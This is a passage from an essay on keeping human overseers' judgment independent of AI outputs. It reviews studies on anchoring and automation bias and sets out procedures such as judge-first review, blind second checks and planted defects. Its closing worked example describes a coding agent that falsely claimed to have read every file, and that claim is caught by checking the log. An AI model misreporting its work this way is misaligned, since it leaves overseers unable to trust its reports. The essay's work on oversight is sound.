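There is experimental support for hiding the computer's scores. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), people compared a culprit's face with three possible matches. The similarity scores were random, yet people thought that candidates with higher scores looked more like the culprit. All the candidates were innocent, and 74% of participants identified one of them as the culprit anyway. (That figure alone doesn't show how many would have done so without the scores.)

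An overseer usually has to see the AI's account eventually, so it matters whether delaying it is enough to protect their judgment. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested this with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing offenders. Participants read about a fictitious man who had raped a colleague. They filled in a standard risk scale based on his age and criminal record, and then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk of reoffending. Some participants also read damning details that the scale does not use, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. Everyone then said whether their own assessment would match the scale's result.

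| When people read the irrelevant details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After using the scale | 72% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details made a clear difference, but delaying them made almost none. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no effect as if it helped. When the researchers excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, that ratio fell to 2.75, which is only weak evidence that delay had no effect.

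This suggests that moving an agent's summary to the end of the review may not solve the problem. But the experiment left out an important step, which is having participants record a judgment of their own first. They knew the scale's result before they read the details, but they had no earlier judgment to defend or explain changing.

Two developers of the worksheet, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, also objected that their method would exclude irrelevant details altogether, and that real assessors never learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists often have little guidance on which facts are relevant. German law also requires psychologists to assess each offender's case individually. Oberlader and Verschuere agree that researchers still need to test the full method, including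 documenting changes, on experts.

An agent's summary is a harder case than the one they were arguing about, because it can bias the reader but is also relevant. It may describe a real defect that she would have missed, and withholding it permanently would lose that information.

People may also disagree about the right order for reviewing evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) recommends that detectives watch camera footage before reading what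 witnesses say. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to start with a recording or its transcript.

The main drawback is that somebody other than the examiner has to sort the information, and a small software team may have nobody free who understands it. The benefit in real casework is also unclear. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error. The FBI's change shows that the method is practical, but not that it has reduced mistakes.

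### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested a judge-first procedure in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. People judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they received either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can also reduce the influence of good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Writing down an answer may have made them more attached to it.

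Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is usually right when they disagree. For the reviewer who was right 55% of the time, the AI was right in about 71% of disagreements. A procedure that made her keep her own answers would catch more of the AI's errors but lower her overall accuracy. A procedure would raise her accuracy only if it helped her recognize which disagreements she was right about.

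In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four judge-first studies with more than 300 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Their measure of "self-anchoring" compares how often clinicians whose first judgment was wrong rejected the AI's correct advice with how often they accepted it. Their measure of automation bias compares how often clinicians whose first judgment was right accepted the AI's wrong advice with how often they rejected it. Both are odds ratios, so a value of 1 means the two responses were equally common.

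| Task | Clinicians | AI's accuracy | Self-anchoring | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In all four studies, clinicians who were right usually resisted wrong advice. Responses to correct advice varied widely: radiologists reading MRI scans rejected it most of the time, while orthopaedists reading X-rays usually accepted it. The X-ray result suggests that having people judge first doesn't have to make them stubborn, though it comes from only seven people and 12 images. Every clinician in these studies answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the figures can't show how much of the stubbornness, or of the resistance to bad advice, came from the procedure.

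Campagner and colleagues treat the MRI result as a bias and suggest teaching the radiologists more about what the AI can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, almost the same as the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in only about 52% of disagreements. Always adopting its answer would have raised their accuracy by one point, so they had little reason to switch unless they could tell which disagreements they had got wrong. The clinicians reading heart traces were right only 56% of the time alone, so by the same calculation the AI would have been right in about 65% of disagreements. These clinicians were much more willing to follow it. When the novice clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, they changed about a quarter of their answers, always towards the AI's.

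People sometimes change their answers after seeing the AI's for reasons other than the AI's influence. The MRI radiologists changed about 6% of their answers, and only about half of those changes were towards the AI's. In the endoscopy study, people watched each video a second time with the AI's marks on it, so some may have changed their answer because they had another look. Experts are inconsistent even without new information. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

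The procedure requires overseers to review every case fully and independently, which takes a lot of effort when a case is a week of an agent's work. But it gives the organisation a record of what its overseers thought before the AI influenced them. The organisation can then measure how often the AI's account changes their decisions, and whether the changes are for the better.

### Prompts that force people to think

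Some systems let people use the AI's answer only after they have made some effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People had to make a first choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to ask for it, or wait while the program prepared it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking.

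Later experiments suggest that effort helps only when it leads people to something that could expose the error. Spearing and colleagues' participants benefited from looking for mistakes in an AI-written police report, which they could compare with an accurate account. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had no such account, and researching online made them more confident even in wrong answers.

Requiring extra work to flag an error can make reviewers approve more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to supply a correct value for each error flagged fewer entries. A company could reverse this effect by requiring written evidence before each approval, such as the line of code that prevents a payment from going through twice. Reviewers might then reject too much, because rejecting would be easier. Requiring evidence for both approvals and rejections would be fairer but slower.

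### Separate judgments and a third person

In a judge-first procedure, the person who makes the final decision has still seen the AI's answer. A stricter method keeps the overseer's judgment separate from the AI's and combines the two by a fixed rule. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a third person decides.

The earlier example of 100 pieces of work shows how much this could help. Ten are faulty, and the AI passes all 100. A checker working alone catches seven of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 18 of the sound ones, so she disagrees with the AI on 25. Suppose the third person correctly judges 80% of the faulty pieces and 80% of the sound pieces among those 25.

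| Who decides | Faulty work approved | Sound work rejected | Cases for a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker who has read the AI's account | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A checker working alone | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| A third person, when the checker and AI disagree | 4.4 | 3.6 | 25 |

The combined method approves about half as much faulty work as the checker who has read the AI's account, and it avoids most of the needless rejections. But this depends on the third person being independent. If that person also reads the AI's account and therefore misses 80% of the faulty work, 8.6 faulty pieces get through (3 + 0.8 × 7), slightly more than with one checker who has read the account. The third person may also struggle with the same cases as the first checker, in which case 80% is too optimistic.

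Forensic laboratories already do something similar with two human examiners. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes 40 firearms cases in which a second examiner worked without knowing the first one's conclusion. In eight cases, the two reached different conclusions about some of the evidence, disagreements that an ordinary check might have concealed. They then discussed their reasons. A third examiner would have analysed the evidence independently if they still couldn't agree, but this was never needed.

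Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because one examiner may be more senior or more persuasive. The laboratory also could not know who was right in real cases. And a person and an AI may share fewer mistakes than two examiners with similar training, or more when the faces are lookalikes. The best evidence for combining people with AI is still the face-matching research, in which the averaged similarity ratings of a person and an AI were more accurate than either alone.

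The same laboratory also checks its examiners with test cases that look like ordinary work. In six such fingerprint cases that went on to full confirmation, the examiners identified the right person every time. Some of the supplies were expensive at first, but outside toxicology, preparing samples cost little per year compared with conventional tests that examiners know about. A software company could plant known defects in the work its overseers review. This wouldn't protect their judgment directly, but the company would learn how many defects they miss while they have the AI's report in front of them. Axon's optional flying-squirrel sentences are a crude version of this test, and a better one would plant errors that sound plausible.

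### People set the requirements, and the AI looks for matches

An organisation can ask people what a good answer has to contain, rather than ask them to approve an AI's verdict, and use the AI only to look for that content. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype of this procedure for AI-written answers to research questions. Dietz argues that people who correct an AI's verdicts tend to rubber-stamp them, while people who grade long answers without help get tired and inconsistent.

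In Dietz's example, an expert reads several AI systems' answers to a question about the effects of the world's appetite for avocados. The answers appear in random order, without the systems' names. She highlights a passage about criminal gangs in Mexico and notes in her own words that the avocado's popularity has increased crime. An AI then rewrites her note as a question that it can check against any answer. She classes this "nugget" as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

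She can then ask the AI which answers contain the nugget, read the passages it found, and reword the question if it matches too much or too little. The AI then scores every answer against her whole list, and she checks whether the resulting ranking makes sense. Every requirement comes from something she wrote, highlighted, classified or edited, so a colleague who disagrees with a score can trace it to a specific nugget.

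This should prevent one kind of anchoring, since the expert forms her own idea of what matters before seeing any AI's verdict. But she gets her ideas from reading AI-written answers, so if they all omit something important, she may omit it too. She could also keep adjusting the list until the ranking puts her favourite system first, although hiding the names makes that harder. And the AI may report a match that isn't there or miss a real one.

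Dietz reports no test with users, so we don't know whether experts judge answers better with the tool than by correcting an AI's verdicts. The method also takes expert time for every new question, so it makes most sense when the same list can serve many answers, as when a company compares ten agents on one task. For a single unusual job, writing the list might take nearly as long as checking the work.

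### Warnings, disclosure and the law

Telling people that an AI wrote something, or warning them not to trust it too much, is easy, but the evidence that this protects their judgment is poor. In the experiments on AI-altered photographs and misleading articles, people were still misled despite an "AI-enhanced" label or a general warning about AI's mistakes. A specific correction helped more. Similarly, a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 results and 8,474 people by Steblay and colleagues (cited by Oberlader and Verschuere) found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they were told to ignore it.

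Laws on AI-written police reports rely partly on disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation describes two bills that American states passed in 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that he or she checked the report for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure, and it bars vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give to the AI. Departments must also keep the first draft, which may be the bill's most useful rule.

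When the AI's draft is kept on file, a defence lawyer can see which sentences the officer changed, so an officer whose testimony contradicts the report can't simply blame the AI. If the AI misheard a line from a film and the officer left the error in, the lawyer can point to that exact sentence, and corrections seem to work when they are specific.

But California's rule preserves the AI's first version of events and not the officer's. An officer who reads the draft before recalling the incident may still absorb its errors, and the saved file will show only that the officer left them unchanged. To protect the officer's memory, a law would have to require a short statement from the officer before the AI produces anything, as Stanley of the ACLU proposed. Certification has a similar weakness. Officers who use the software already swear that their reports are true, but the report that placed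 an absent officer at the scene still reached prosecutors in King County.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Awareness alone probably won't help much, judging by research on warnings. The power to override is more useful, provided the overseer has a way to find out when to use it.

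The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds less protection than it seems to, because two people looking at the same innocent lookalike could easily make the same mistake. It would add more if each also had to examine evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time.

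### Reviewing an agent's finished task

The release manager, whose agent found three real defects but falsely claimed to have read every file, could combine several of these procedures. Her review might go like this:

1. Before the agent starts, she writes down what the service must and must not do. One requirement is that money coming in raises an account's balance and money going out lowers it.
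2. When the agent finishes, a separate program goes through the log and lists the files the agent opened and the tests it ran, with their raw results. The program holds back the agent's summary and any remarks the agent made along the way.
3. She looks at the lists and the code. She starts with the unopened files that affect her requirements, then picks a few others at random.
4. She records a verdict on each requirement and how sure she is of it. She might be certain that the balance is wrong, but only fairly confident that the service can't charge a customer twice.
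5. Now she reads the agent's summary. She marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked, and follows up the defects she hadn't found.
6. She can add new concerns freely. To drop one that she had called certain, she has to cite the code that changed her mind, and a colleague who hasn't read the summary has to agree.
7. She makes the final decision, and the company keeps it alongside her first verdicts.

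She gets the summary at the fifth step, after she has formed her own opinions but while she can still use its description of three defects. By then, the list of opened files has already exposed the agent's false claim.

The example favors the procedure because one of her requirements happens to match the defect the agent missed. A manager who hadn't thought about balances would have to find the error among 46 unopened files of unfamiliar code, and might well fail. She can also encounter the agent's account before the fifth step. If the agent has edited the code, the comments and test names may describe what the code is supposed to do. Dror and colleagues discuss a similar problem with handwriting, where the meaning of the words can bias an examiner who only needs to study the letters. Removing the comments would solve the problem in the code but make the code harder to follow.

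No experiment has tested this sequence as a whole, and applying it to every task would use up much of the time the agent saved. A company could reserve it for releases where a mistake would be expensive, plus a small random sample of routine ones. The sample would show how often the summary changes a reviewer's verdict on routine releases, where problems are easiest to overlook.

### The procedures compared

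| Procedure | What it is meant to block | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the order of information | Other people's conclusions shaping the first look at the evidence | Withholding irrelevant details helped in one experiment, but delaying them did not; no test of the full method on experts | Someone else has to sort the information |
| Recording a judgment first | The AI's answer replacing the overseer's own | Less harm from wrong advice, but also less use of right advice | A full first review of every case |
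| Prompts that force thought | Accepting an answer without thinking | Less overreliance in a 2021 experiment; later results are mixed | Slower work that people dislike |
| Separate judgments, with a third person for disagreements | The AI's account influencing everyone who decides | Blind checks reveal disagreement between human examiners; little evidence on combining a person with an AI in this way | Two reviews of every case and sometimes three |
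| Requirements set by people, with the AI finding matches | The AI deciding what matters | A prototype with no reported user test | Expert time for each new kind of task |
| Warnings, disclosure and certification | Unthinking trust in AI-written text | General warnings do little; a saved first draft makes specific corrections possible | Cheap, but may create false reassurance |
| Recalling the event first | False details filling gaps in memory | Witnesses who completed a checklist first resisted misleading composites better | A few minutes, soon after the event; no help with details the person never noticed |
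| Reading arguments for both answers | Hearing only the AI's side | Weaker pull towards the AI's answer, but no significant gain in overall accuracy | More reading, and less accurate stated probabilities in one study |
| Looking for errors with access to the source | False details passing unnoticed | Looking for errors and watching footage each removed much of a false report's effect | Time, and a source that the overseer can understand |
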